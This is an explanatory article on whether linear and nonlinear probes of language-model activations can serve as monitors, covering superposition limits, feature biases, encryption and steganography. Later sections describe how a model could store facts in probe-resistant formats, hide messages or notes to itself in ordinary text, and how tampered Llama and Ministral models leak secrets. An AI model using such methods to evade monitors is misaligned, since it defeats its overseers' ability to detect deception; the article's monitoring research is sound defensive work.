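*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example h = z₁ − z₂, where the two features are present independently and with equal probability. A nonlinear decoder can estimate z₁ as the positive part of h and z₂ as the positive part of −h. It errs only when both features are present and cancel. If each is present 5% of the time, this decoder explains about 95% of the variance in z₁, and the share approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear estimate explains 50%, however rare the features are.

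However, a feature that is hard to estimate linearly can still be easy to detect, and a monitor only has to detect it. In this case, a threshold of 0.5 on h detects z₁ 95% of the time, with no false alarms.

Superposition can also destroy information. Shi and colleagues place three feature directions of equal length 120 degrees apart in a plane. When all three features are equally active, their directions add up to zero, the same activation as when none is active. No decoder, linear or nonlinear, can tell these two cases apart.

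### How many dimensions a linear decoder needs

Garg and colleagues consider m possible features, of which at most k are active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1. They ask how many dimensions d an activation needs for a decoder to recover every feature's value to within a tolerance ε on every allowed input. The designer can choose both the features' directions and the decoder.

If the decoder can be nonlinear, about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing signals from few measurements. One decoder that achieves this picks the combination of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the activation. With suitable feature directions, it recovers every feature exactly.

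For linear decoders, Garg and colleagues prove two bounds, which leave out factors that depend only on ε:

dimensions that are enough: k² · log m

dimensions that are necessary: (k² / log k) · log(m/k)

Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs and roughly quadruples the number a linear one needs. The number of possible features matters much less, because the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with it. Even with linear probes, an activation can hold exponentially more features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active at once.

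The factor k² arises because interference from active features can add up. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If k active features all shift a probe's output in the same direction, the total interference is about k/√d, and keeping it below ε requires d to be at least k²/ε². The factor log m accounts for the pairs among the m features that overlap the most.

To show that no other choice of directions would do much better, Garg and colleagues put the response of every probe to every feature in an m × m table. The diagonal entries must all be close to 1, because they are each probe's response to its own feature. Every response passes through only d dimensions, so the table has a rank of at most d, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. A theorem by Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and very small entries everywhere else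 must have a high rank. If d is too small, some probe must therefore respond to a wrong feature by more than ε/k.

One such response would not push the error past the tolerance, but the same argument shows that every sufficiently large group of features contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some probe to respond by more than ε/k to each of at least 2k other features. At least k of those features push the probe's score in the same direction. If an input has exactly k features active, all pushing in that direction, the score shifts by more than k × ε/k = ε and the probe fails.

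Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe barely helps. Garg and colleagues prove nearly the same lower bound for yes/no features when each probe only has to score above its threshold if the feature is present and not otherwise. An activation function that always rises with its input keeps scores in the same order, so it can't separate cases that the weighted sum mixed up. The bound therefore covers the kind of probe that monitors use. It also covers the encoding step of a standard sparse autoencoder, which is also a weighted sum with a bias and a simple activation function.

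*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to a case with a million possible features, 100 of them active at once. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, while linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, which would be more than enough for a nonlinear decoder but far too few for a linear one.

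These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors. The example also falls outside the range in which Garg and colleagues prove their bound on recovering feature values. That bound requires a tolerance above √5·k^1.5/√m, which is about 2.2 here, more than twice the largest value a feature can have. The example is within their stated range for yes/no features.

A more important limit for monitoring is that the theorem covers all m features together. It guarantees that some probe fails on some input, but that may not be the deception probe. In the example with three features in one number, z₃ was perfectly readable while z₁ was almost lost. A model could likewise keep one feature almost free of interference and let the others interfere with each other.

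### Worst cases and typical cases

A probe that fails on one rare combination of features may still work nearly all the time. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features first, then draws every feature's direction at random. The interference terms now have random signs and largely cancel. Their total grows like √(k/d) instead of k/√d, so the dimensions needed grow in proportion to k, as they do for nonlinear decoders. Without noise, all m probes are accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

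d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

For a million features, 100 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,300 dimensions. With 25 active features it gives about 3,800, which would fit in a typical activation. Garg and colleagues' construction, which covers every combination, would need about 2.6 million dimensions for 100 active features. That is no use here, because a million dimensions would be enough to give each feature its own.

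Even Vompa's formula is stricter than a monitor needs, because it requires a million probes to be right simultaneously. For a single probe in 4,096 dimensions, with random directions and 100 other features active at a value of 1, the interference is typically about √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would give a false alarm on about one input in 1,500. But if someone picked the 100 features out of a million that overlap most with the probe, the interference would be about 6, or six times the signal.

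Vompa tested the theory with up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 trials for each setting. When failures were rare, a refined version of the formula predicted their frequency closely. Both the theory and these tests use random directions, but training doesn't place features at random, and the features active in a real text are related to one another. A trained model's directions are also fixed, so a combination of features that causes an error will cause it every time, and an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly.

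### Combinations missing from the training data

A monitor's training examples can't cover every combination of features that will occur in use. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested decoders for compositional generalisation, which is the ability to work on new combinations of features seen in training.

Their smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with at most two active at once. Suppose the directions are 120 degrees apart and the one for z₁ is twice as long as the others. The probe has to detect when z₁ exceeds 0.5. During training, z₁ appears only with z₂, and z₃ also appears only with z₂. The probe can separate the training examples perfectly with weights at right angles to the direction for z₂, which, suitably scaled, give the score

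s = z₁ − z₃/2

The unwanted term −z₃/2 does no harm in training because z₁ and z₃ are never active together. In the test they are active together, so if z₁ is 0.7 and z₃ is 0.8, the score is 0.3 and the probe misses the feature. When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses half the cases it should catch, though it never raises a false alarm.

More varied training data would not fully solve this. A linear probe could ignore both z₂ and z₃ only if its weights were perpendicular to two different directions in a plane, which is impossible. A nonlinear decoder with access to the three directions can recover the values exactly, because every point in the plane lies between just two of those directions.

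The larger tests used 50 to 10,000 features with random directions, usually with 10 features active at once. In one setting, 100 features shared 47 dimensions, which is close to the minimum needed for nonlinear recovery, so the tests were difficult for linear probes by design. When the first feature was active, the other active features came only from the first half of the list in training and only from the second half in testing. The task was again to say whether the first feature exceeded 0.5, and guessing would be right about half the time.

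Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared several decoders:

- A linear probe read the activations directly.
- Sparse autoencoders of several types first rewrote the activations as sparse sums, and a linear classifier then read the coefficients.
- Classical dictionary learning did the same, but alternated between searching for the best sparse sum for each activation and adjusting the directions.
- An "oracle" received the true directions and only had to search for the sparse sum.

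The oracle's accuracy was about 97% at every size. With up to 500 features, dictionary learning reached 92% and linear probes 83%. In the setting with 47 dimensions and at least 1,000 training examples, dictionary learning reached 88% and linear probes 68%. Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over linear probes, even with more training data.

The oracle succeeded because it was given the true directions and could search for the sparse combination that produced each activation. With random directions and enough dimensions, two different sparse combinations almost never produce the same activation, so the search almost always has one right answer. The oracle didn't learn from the training examples, so it could also handle combinations that were missing from them. Its success shows that the information was present and recoverable, but the oracle isn't a practical monitor because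 nobody has a list of a real model's true directions.

The sparse autoencoders mostly learned wrong directions. When 10 of 5,000 features were active, a standard autoencoder switched on about 120 features, and only about one was correct. Another type, which always selects a fixed number of features, chose about 10 and got 3% of them right. Dictionary learning also failed to find the right directions at this size.

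Barin-Pacela and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of how much the autoencoder's directions matter. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, they blame the autoencoder's quick, fixed way of computing coefficients, and report that replacing it with a fresh search for each input helps substantially, even with the autoencoder's own directions. In a revised version, they report that this replacement does little and that the directions are the main problem. At 5,000 features, the search raised the average correlation between recovered and true features from about 0.25 to 0.4 at best, while the oracle reached about 0.95. These figures support the revised account, at least for large numbers of features.

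A linear probe can be almost useless for estimating all the features in an activation and still detect one of them fairly well. With 10,000 features, the average correlation between the probe's estimates and the true features fell below 0.1, but its AUROC for the one feature in the task was still about 0.93 on the new combinations.

### When interference helps

The theory so far treats interference as noise, but real features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Each feature was the presence of one word, so the researchers knew every feature, unlike in a language model.

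The autoencoders gave related words similar directions, so the words helped reconstruct one another. For instance, "December" added to the signal for "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared together, their contributions nearly cancelled, which avoided a false signal for "Christmas". The months were not at right angles to one another, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in them.

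In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, only the 522 most frequent words passed a test of linear recovery, which required a linear decoder to explain about half of the variance. Another 4,073 words could be recovered only with a nonlinear decoder. A monitor wouldn't necessarily miss those words, because the autoencoder's own decoder is a weighted sum with a bias, followed by a step that sets negative results to zero. As with h = z₁ − z₂, a threshold on the same weighted sum could detect much of what that decoder recovers.

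A method that relies on related features can fail when those features are absent. The autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" reasonably well in ordinary passages, with the help of related words such as the band members' surnames, but it almost completely failed when "Beatles" was the only word in the input. A probe for deception could similarly depend on the topics that usually accompany deception in its training data. It would then do well on a test set with the same topics but could miss deception about something else.

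Prieto and colleagues point out that their autoencoders are much simpler than language models. Whether a deception probe behaves like this is an open question, but the experiment shows that correlated features can make a probe look better than it would be on new combinations of those features.

### What real models make readable

Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, how many are active at once or what their true directions are, so an operator can't use the bounds to determine whether linear probes can work on a given model. Researchers can only train probes and measure how well they work.

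Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared decoders on eight text classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. On Gemma-2-2B, linear probes on the raw activations averaged 95.6% accuracy, dictionary learning 95.8% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. On a smaller model, Pythia-70M, all three averaged between 92.2% and 92.4%. Sparse decoding's large advantage on synthetic data almost disappeared. However, none of these tasks tested combinations of features that were left out of training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that does. The results show that linear probes work well for common properties of text in familiar settings, but not how well they work on new combinations.

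Linear probes can also read some features in language models that one would expect them to miss. One example is the XOR ("exclusive or") of two features, which is present when exactly one of them is. A linear probe can read it reliably only if the model adds a component to the activation that depends on both features, much as the linear decoder of two neurons needed a third neuron that fired only when both did.

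Meta's LLaMA-2-13B appears to do this even for pairs of features that seem unrelated. One test used statements about where cities are, with and without the word "not". Half began with "Alice:" and the other half with "Bob:". Linear probes at a middle layer could detect almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". The model has no obvious use for this combination.

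Nobody has established why the XOR is there. The model may compute many combinations early on in case they are useful in later layers. Or it may represent "not" slightly differently depending on the name, a difference a probe could pick up. A repeat of the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Linear probes don't always read XORs well. In a preliminary test on another model, probes read a name and the sentiment of a review with over 90% accuracy each, but the XOR of the two with at most 75%. Linear probes also did poorly on the colour of an Othello stone, which is an XOR. A model can't give every XOR its own strong direction, since just 20 features have over a million possible XORs. Still, the LLaMA result makes it less likely that a linear probe will miss a feature merely because it depends on two others.

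Extra directions for XORs can also mislead a probe. Suppose a probe for true statements is trained only on statements without "not". In those statements, truth always matches the XOR of "true" and "contains 'not'", so the probe learns to use both directions. If truth has a strength of 2, the XOR has a strength of 1 and the probe weights each direction by its strength, a true statement without "not" scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. In a true statement that contains "not", the XOR has the opposite sign, so the score drops to 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. If both strengths were 1, the score would drop from 2 to 0 and the probe would detect nothing.

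In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations varied less along the XOR directions than along those of the basic features, which should limit the damage. Truth probes trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" worked well on statements beginning with "Bob:", but probes trained only on statements without "not" did less well on statements that contained it.

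## Must information that a model uses be readable from its activations?

If a fact changes what a model does, some part of the model must respond to that fact. This is a general reason to expect that a monitor could read the fact too.

1. A fact, such as whether the user is a child, changes the activations at some layer.
2. The changed activations lead to a different output.
3. The remaining layers are a fixed calculation that turns those activations into the output.
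4. That calculation therefore responds to the fact, so a copy of it, followed by a check of the result, works as a decoder.

In a model with 40 layers, this decoder would need at most the remaining 20 layers and the final check to read a fact at layer 20. That is far more computation than a linear probe needs, but the operator already runs those layers for every token.

At the last layer, the decoder can even be linear. A standard model gives each possible next token a score, which (leaving out a rescaling) is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last activation, h. Suppose the model scores "Yes" above "No" when the fact is true and below it when the fact is false. If u and v are the weights for the two words, the fact is true exactly when

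(u − v)·h > 0

This is a linear probe with a threshold of zero. It is guaranteed to work, but it isn't very useful, because at that point anyone could read the answer instead. Monitors are most valuable for facts that the answer doesn't reveal, and the argument is weaker for those facts.

### What the later layers leave out

The later layers use the current token's activation and, through attention, keys and values from earlier tokens. A fact may therefore depend on several tokens at once, just as a stimulus may show only in the joint activity of two neurons. The decoder needs every activation that the later layers use.

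Information can also be spread over several layers. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial sequences with known rules. They illustrate with a rule that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. If you have seen only "01", the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. If you have seen only "10", you could be at either of two points in the cycle. The next digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A good predictor has to keep track of this difference, even though its prediction for the next digit is the same in both cases.

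One of the transformers learned sequences made of two random bits followed by their XOR. An ideal predictor of these sequences can be in 36 states of knowledge, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. A linear decoder trained to recover the state did poorly when given the activations of any one layer, including the last, but did well when given the activations of all the layers together. Distances between the decoded states closely matched distances between the true states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). A linear probe on any one layer would therefore have missed some of the information this model kept for predicting later tokens. The models were tiny, however, and the processes that generated their data had only three to five hidden states.

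A further weakness is that the later layers may reveal only the effect of a fact. Suppose a model refuses a request if it is dangerous or if the user is a child, and each is independently true half the time. The model then refuses three quarters of all requests, and two thirds of those are dangerous. Knowing whether the model refused gives this much information about danger:

1 − ¾ × 0.92 ≈ 0.31 bits

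A full answer would be 1 bit. An earlier layer may hold the two facts separately, but running the remaining layers produces only the decision.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where an AI system's output does not reveal that a diamond has been stolen. The system guards the diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. If a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, the system has to take the trick into account to predict the image, but the image is the same as if the diamond were still there. The difference might show up later, for instance if the picture tears, but someone would have to think of testing for that.

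### Finding the right decoder

Even if a decoder exists, the argument doesn't show how to find it. Christiano and colleagues imagine giving the system a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. At least two decoders would fit these examples perfectly. One translates what the system has worked out, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when the developers most need the truth. If the labels contain human mistakes, training will favour the decoder that imitates people, because it reproduces those mistakes.

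One possible remedy is to prefer the decoder that does less computation, but this may not select the honest one. The honest decoder could reuse the system's own work, while the other has to simulate a person's reasoning. But the system may describe the world very differently from people, for example by listing what is at each point in space. To find the diamond, the honest decoder would then have to search through all those points. This search takes longer as the system's description gets more detailed, while the computation needed to imitate a person may stay the same. Christiano and colleagues think that translation from existing models may already be complex "even if it is ultimately possible".

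The examples are deliberately chosen worst cases, so they are not evidence that today's models work this way. Researchers can stage deceptions themselves, so they know the correct label even when an onlooker would be fooled. This helps with the kinds of deception they think to stage, but it doesn't guarantee that the decoder will work on others.

### Two features learned equally well

A search can also go wrong when the right decoder is very simple. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. They trained one output to match an easy feature, the value of a single entry, and the other to match a hard feature, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The remaining 27 entries were noise.

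The network learned to report both features perfectly, including on new lists. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later article about these experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. Since variance grows with the square of distance, the easy feature moved the activations about √(50/5) ≈ 3.2 times as far as the hard one.

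This is partly because the network learned the easy feature first. A linear probe could read that feature with at least 98% accuracy before any training. The feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

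The other reason is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute the XOR of two inputs, X and Y, by subtracting a unit for "both" from a unit for "at least one". It can also add a unit for "only X" to a unit for "only Y".

| X | Y | At least one | Both | Only X | Only Y | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
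| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair of units can't distinguish "only X" from "only Y", and the second pair can't distinguish "neither" from "both". Each pair loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no calculation can fully convert one into the other. A large network can mix such methods, which spreads the variance associated with the hard feature across many directions.

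To allow for this, the researchers gave each combination of the relevant inputs its own label. Four inputs have 16 combinations, and any function of the inputs is a weighted sum of those labels. A large gap remained for networks that had learned both features at the same time, but it disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first. The two causes together therefore seem to explain the bias, but the researchers could run this test only because they knew exactly which inputs mattered.

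Rare features, present in 10% of examples, also explained less variance than common features, present in 50%. Some of this difference arises because a feature that is present with probability p and always shifts the activation by the same amount adds variance in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones. The same arithmetic would apply to deception if it is rare in the texts that someone searches.

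The bias has exceptions. Small transformers generally represented simpler features more strongly near their output, but some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. One common training method, combined with randomly switching off units, produced a slight bias toward the hard feature. All these networks were small and their tasks artificial, but a separate study by Fel and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in larger networks trained on photographs.

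### What a search without labels finds first

Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise activations, finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction that explains most of the remaining variation, and so on. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the first two directions, the network could still output the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. A plot of the first two directions showed two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature moved to later directions.

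Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists use to compare brains with models, has the same weakness. For each system, researchers list how far apart the activations are for every pair of inputs, then check how well the two lists agree. By this measure, a network trained on both features was very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks.

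Sparse autoencoders may also neglect features like the hard one, because their training rewards them for reproducing the largest part of the variance. In an idealised case, a feature shifts the activation by an amount a along a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. If the autoencoder gives it the coefficient c, the feature adds this to the training total:

(a − c)² + λc

The total is lowest when c = a − λ/2, or when c = 0 if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 3.2 gets a coefficient of 2.2, but one of strength 1 gets 0 and disappears. Lampinen and colleagues expected a bias of this general kind but did not train any sparse autoencoders to check.

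A linear probe with the right labels could read the hard feature from the same layer without error. The network's final step is a weighted sum, so its weights for the hard feature already form such a probe. A weak signal only needs larger weights. The network also used this signal. Adding or subtracting the average difference between activations with and without the hard feature flipped the network's answer about that feature on every list, without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller push than flipping the answer about the easy feature.

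Labels are enough only if they distinguish the hard feature from easier ones. In another test, the researchers trained new classifiers on the network's activations, using labels that the hard and easy features predicted equally well. When both features were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. A deception probe that learned to detect a nervous tone or a typical topic in its training examples could therefore miss other deception, even if the activations contained a readable signal for it.

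Lampinen and colleagues (2025) warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and overlook others that matter just as much. Causal experiments help only partly, because researchers often use the same biased methods to choose what to test. The features they find are real and the network uses them, but the list may be incomplete.

### Computing on encrypted data

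The hard feature was faint but had a simple format. Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute correctly on data that looks random. Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext that is unreadable without a secret key. With most methods, you have to decrypt the ciphertext before you can calculate with the message. A homomorphic method, as *Crypto-Nets* (2014) explains, lets someone without the key add and multiply ciphertexts. Decrypting the results gives the sums and products of the original messages.

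A method that van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues published in 2010 shows how this can work. The key is a secret odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, you choose a small random number r and a large random number q, and calculate

c = m + 2r + pq

To decrypt c, you divide it by p and look at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. With p = 101, the bits 1 and 0 might become

1 + 2×3 + 101×7 = 714

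0 + 2×2 + 101×12 = 1,216

The two ciphertexts add up to 1,930, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 101. Since 11 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1, which is 1 + 0. Their product is 868,224, which leaves a remainder of 28. This is even, so the product decrypts to 0, which is 1 × 0. The person who adds and multiplies the ciphertexts doesn't need to know p. Adding bits in this way gives their XOR and multiplying them gives their AND, and any calculation on bits can be built from these steps.

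The bit 1 could also have been encrypted as 1,015, with r = 2 and q = 10. According to *A review of homomorphic encryption and software tools* (2015), this randomness is essential when anyone can encrypt messages, because an eavesdropper could otherwise encrypt every likely message and look for a match. Security then depends on how hard the message is to recover without the key. A key as small as 101 would be easy to guess, so real systems use enormous numbers. With a secure system, even a probe trained on perfect labels would do no better than chance at recovering the bit.

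Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a system can use features systematically without storing them in any straightforward format. But encryption doesn't defeat the argument from later layers. For an encrypted fact to change text that people can read, some layer has to decrypt the fact or its effect, so the means of decryption would be in the model's weights, which the operator has. A decoder of limited size would still exist, but finding it could require working out how the later layers work. The argument fails only if decryption happens outside the model, as when a customer sends encrypted data to a company's server and keeps the key.

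### Would training lead to encryption?

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that trained networks normally work like this, because homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. The example above shows one reason it is slow. The ciphertexts 714 and 1,216 leave remainders of 7 and 4, and their product leaves 28. Multiplying by 714 again gives 28 × 7 = 196, which is larger than the key, so the remainder becomes 95. Because 95 is odd, the result decrypts to 1 instead of 0. Longer calculations therefore need larger numbers or extra steps that keep the remainders small. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that calculations of any length are possible, but *Crypto-Nets* notes that practical methods still had to limit the number of operations.

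Early attempts to run neural networks on encrypted data were limited. *Data Privacy with Homomorphic Encryption in Neural Networks Training and Inference* (2023) describes one that left out the nonlinear step between layers to save computation, which makes the whole network equivalent to a single weighted sum. It was still slow and inaccurate. Later methods were faster, so the computation required is not fixed, but a language model has a limited number of layers and would have to use some of them for encryption instead of predicting text. Ordinary training to predict the next token does not reward this.

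This kind of encryption is also fragile. If a rounding error changes 714 to 715, the remainder becomes 8 and the bit flips from 1 to 0. Language models round numbers constantly and often still work well when their weights are stored less precisely. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) found a related constraint in simple linear networks. Two such networks can compute the same function with very different activations. For example, one layer can multiply a number by ten if the next layer divides it by ten. But an error of 0.01 in the next layer's weight then changes the output by ten times as much. Networks that tolerate errors in their weights have much less choice of activations and must use ones suited to their task.

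Small transformers also seem to learn readable formats when other formats would work. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicted the XOR sequences perfectly, but a linear decoder could not recover its state of knowledge. The transformer trained on the same task did have a linear format, though only across all its layers together.

Anything like full encryption would take a lot of resources and be fragile, which are good reasons to doubt that ordinary training would produce it. These reasons apply much less to simple disguises. For example, a model could store a fact as whether two numbers have the same sign. This takes only one extra number and tolerates small errors, but a linear probe can't read it reliably. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would favour such a format, but training that penalised a model whenever a linear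 probe raised a flag might favour it.

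## Can activations reveal a message hidden in a model's text?

Steganography hides a message inside innocent-looking content so that nobody suspects it is there. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists. A language model could use steganography to slip a password into a friendly email, or to leave itself notes that its operators read as something else. A text monitor would have difficulty catching this because it has access only to the disguised text, while an activation monitor can measure the model's internal activity as it produces that text.

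### Measuring how well a message is hidden

The classic illustration is the prisoners' problem, which Simmons published in 1984. Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter and will separate them at the first sign of a hidden message. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, which revises a paper from 1998, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Innocent letters follow one probability distribution, P, and letters with a hidden message follow another, Q. The warden knows both but lacks the secret key that Alice and Bob share. The measure of security is the relative entropy between the two distributions:

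D = sum over all possible letters x of P(x) · log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

If D is zero, the distributions are identical and reading the letter gives the warden no advantage over guessing. Cachin calls this perfect security.

Suppose half of innocent letters mention the weather, compared with three quarters of letters with a hidden message, and the letters don't differ in any other way. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.21 bits

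Cachin proves that a warden who never accuses an innocent sender misses at least a fraction 2^(−D) of hidden messages, which is 87% here. In this example the warden misses all of them, because an innocent sender might write either kind of letter. A long correspondence is easier to judge. Out of 100 letters, about 50 would mention the weather if Alice were innocent, and about 75 if she were hiding messages. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing her shrinks exponentially with the number of letters, at a rate set by D.

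The measure is reliable only if the description of innocent text is accurate. Cachin gives the example of a message encrypted into a string of random bits, which counts as perfectly secure if innocent prisoners are assumed to send random bits too, but a real warden would block such a letter.

Nobody has a reliable description of language model text that contains no hidden message. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that building one for a model's written reasoning is circular, because someone would first have to know which samples contain nothing hidden. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, so a description based on one may not fit another. Even with a perfect description, comparing distributions can't catch every hidden message, because perfectly secure methods of hiding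 messages exist in practice as well as in theory.

A model's writing style is weak evidence for or against a hidden message, because even innocent fine-tuning changes how a model writes, and hiding a message may change it very little. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) calculate that, in one favourable case, a model could hide ten bits in every token while its next-token probabilities differed from the original model's by only about 0.04 bits. This case assumes that the message never requires a word to which the original model gives a low probability. In their experiments the differences were larger, but mostly still within the range that heavy fine-tuning can produce.

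### Why the activations might give it away

A model that hides a secret in its text has to choose its words according to that secret, so by the earlier argument about later layers, the secret must also affect the activations. Someone with the code can recover the secret from the finished text, but a text monitor without the code can't. The activations may hold the secret in a simpler form, before the model encodes it in words.

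Finding the secret in a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model is hiding it in its text. If the secret was in the prompt, the activations of a model that hides nothing may also contain some trace of it. A useful test therefore checks whether a probe can recover the secret much more easily from the suspect model's activations than from the original model's.

A probe can detect harmful intent that a reader could not see in enciphered text, but this depends largely on whether the model can decode the cipher. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied probes trained to recognize harmful requests to the activations of a Llama 3.1 model as it processed requests in five ciphers. The model couldn't decode the ciphers, and the probes had an AUROC of about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning taught the model to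 decode them, the same probes reached an AUROC of up to 98.85% without retraining.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested probes on ciphers that were absent from their training data, including some from unfamiliar families. The probes were trained on activations pooled across several fine-tuned versions of a model, some with ciphers and some without, and this pooling was key to making them work on new ciphers. In both cases, however, the probe had to detect harmful content, a familiar category with plentiful labelled examples, whereas a password or a private plan doesn't belong to such a category.

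### Reading a planted secret

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* looks for the secret itself. In its scenario, an organization runs a model on its own computers, believing that confidential data can't leave. Someone has already tampered with the model so that it hides secrets from its prompts in ordinary answers, which the organization publishes. Westphal and colleagues built such models from Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. They represented each four-letter secret as 32 bits. Depending on the model and the training, 17% to 78% of answers to familiar kinds of prompts carried all 32 bits correctly.

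To test detection, they generated 1,000 answers with a different secret each time, using prompts unlike those in training, and recorded activations at four layers. They tried two kinds of linear probe:

- One set of 32 probes predicted the individual hidden bits. Training them requires knowledge of the code.
- Another probe predicted a list of numbers that represents the secret as a whole, using the activations at all 32 tokens of the answer. Training it requires the secrets but not the code.

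For the first kind, the tampered and original models looked alike through the intermediate layers and then diverged. At the final layer, the probes usually predicted 95 to 100% of the bits correctly in the tampered models and about 60% in the originals. Results were weaker for one of the four codes and for versions of Ministral in which training had changed all the weights.

Success is also least surprising at the final layer. In a tampered model, the next word depends on the hidden bit, so a probe given the right labels may partly be detecting the upcoming word. This is close to decoding the finished text with a known code. The similar scores at intermediate layers fit this explanation.

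The second kind of probe is a better test of what a defender without the code could do. Its score is the similarity between the predicted list of numbers and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Westphal and colleagues report that the score was higher for tampered models than for the originals for every code, though the difference was smaller than for individual bits. The score was still higher in every case when a quarter of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions, which helped the model keep more of its general ability. In one Llama model, it rose from 0.18 to 0.51.

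They also scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the output. The bit probes then distinguished tampered models from originals in only three of eight cases. The other probe did better. In one such test on Llama, similarity was 0.34 in the original and 0.42 or 0.49 in the tampered versions, depending on how much of the model the training had changed. In Ministral, it rose from 0.25 to 0.51 when training added a small set of weights, but fell slightly to 0.22 when training changed all the model's weights. A probe can therefore detect signs of hiding even when nobody can recover the secret from the text, but it can also miss them.

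### Does detection survive harder conditions?

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to five models and allowed any four characters from a set of 95, which gives about 81 million (95⁴) possible secrets. The tampered models got about 97% of the individual bits right. If each of a secret's 32 bits were independently right 97% of the time, the whole secret would be correct in about 38% of cases (0.97³²). The measured rates for whole secrets ranged from 37.5% to 61.5%.

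Besides the linear probe, they used a small nonlinear network. They measured how well each probe could read the secrets in the unmodified model and repeated the measurement to see how much the score varied. They then set a threshold for each probe meant to give 5% false positives. A model counted as detected only if its score passed the threshold at every layer they examined.

| Model | Secrets passed on intact | Average change on six ability tests, in points | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
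|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | −1.5 | detected | detected |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.5% | −3.7 | detected | missed |
| Ministral-8B | 61.5% | −6.4 | detected | detected |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.5% | −1.3 | missed | detected |
| Phi-4-14B | 37.5% | −0.8 | detected | detected |

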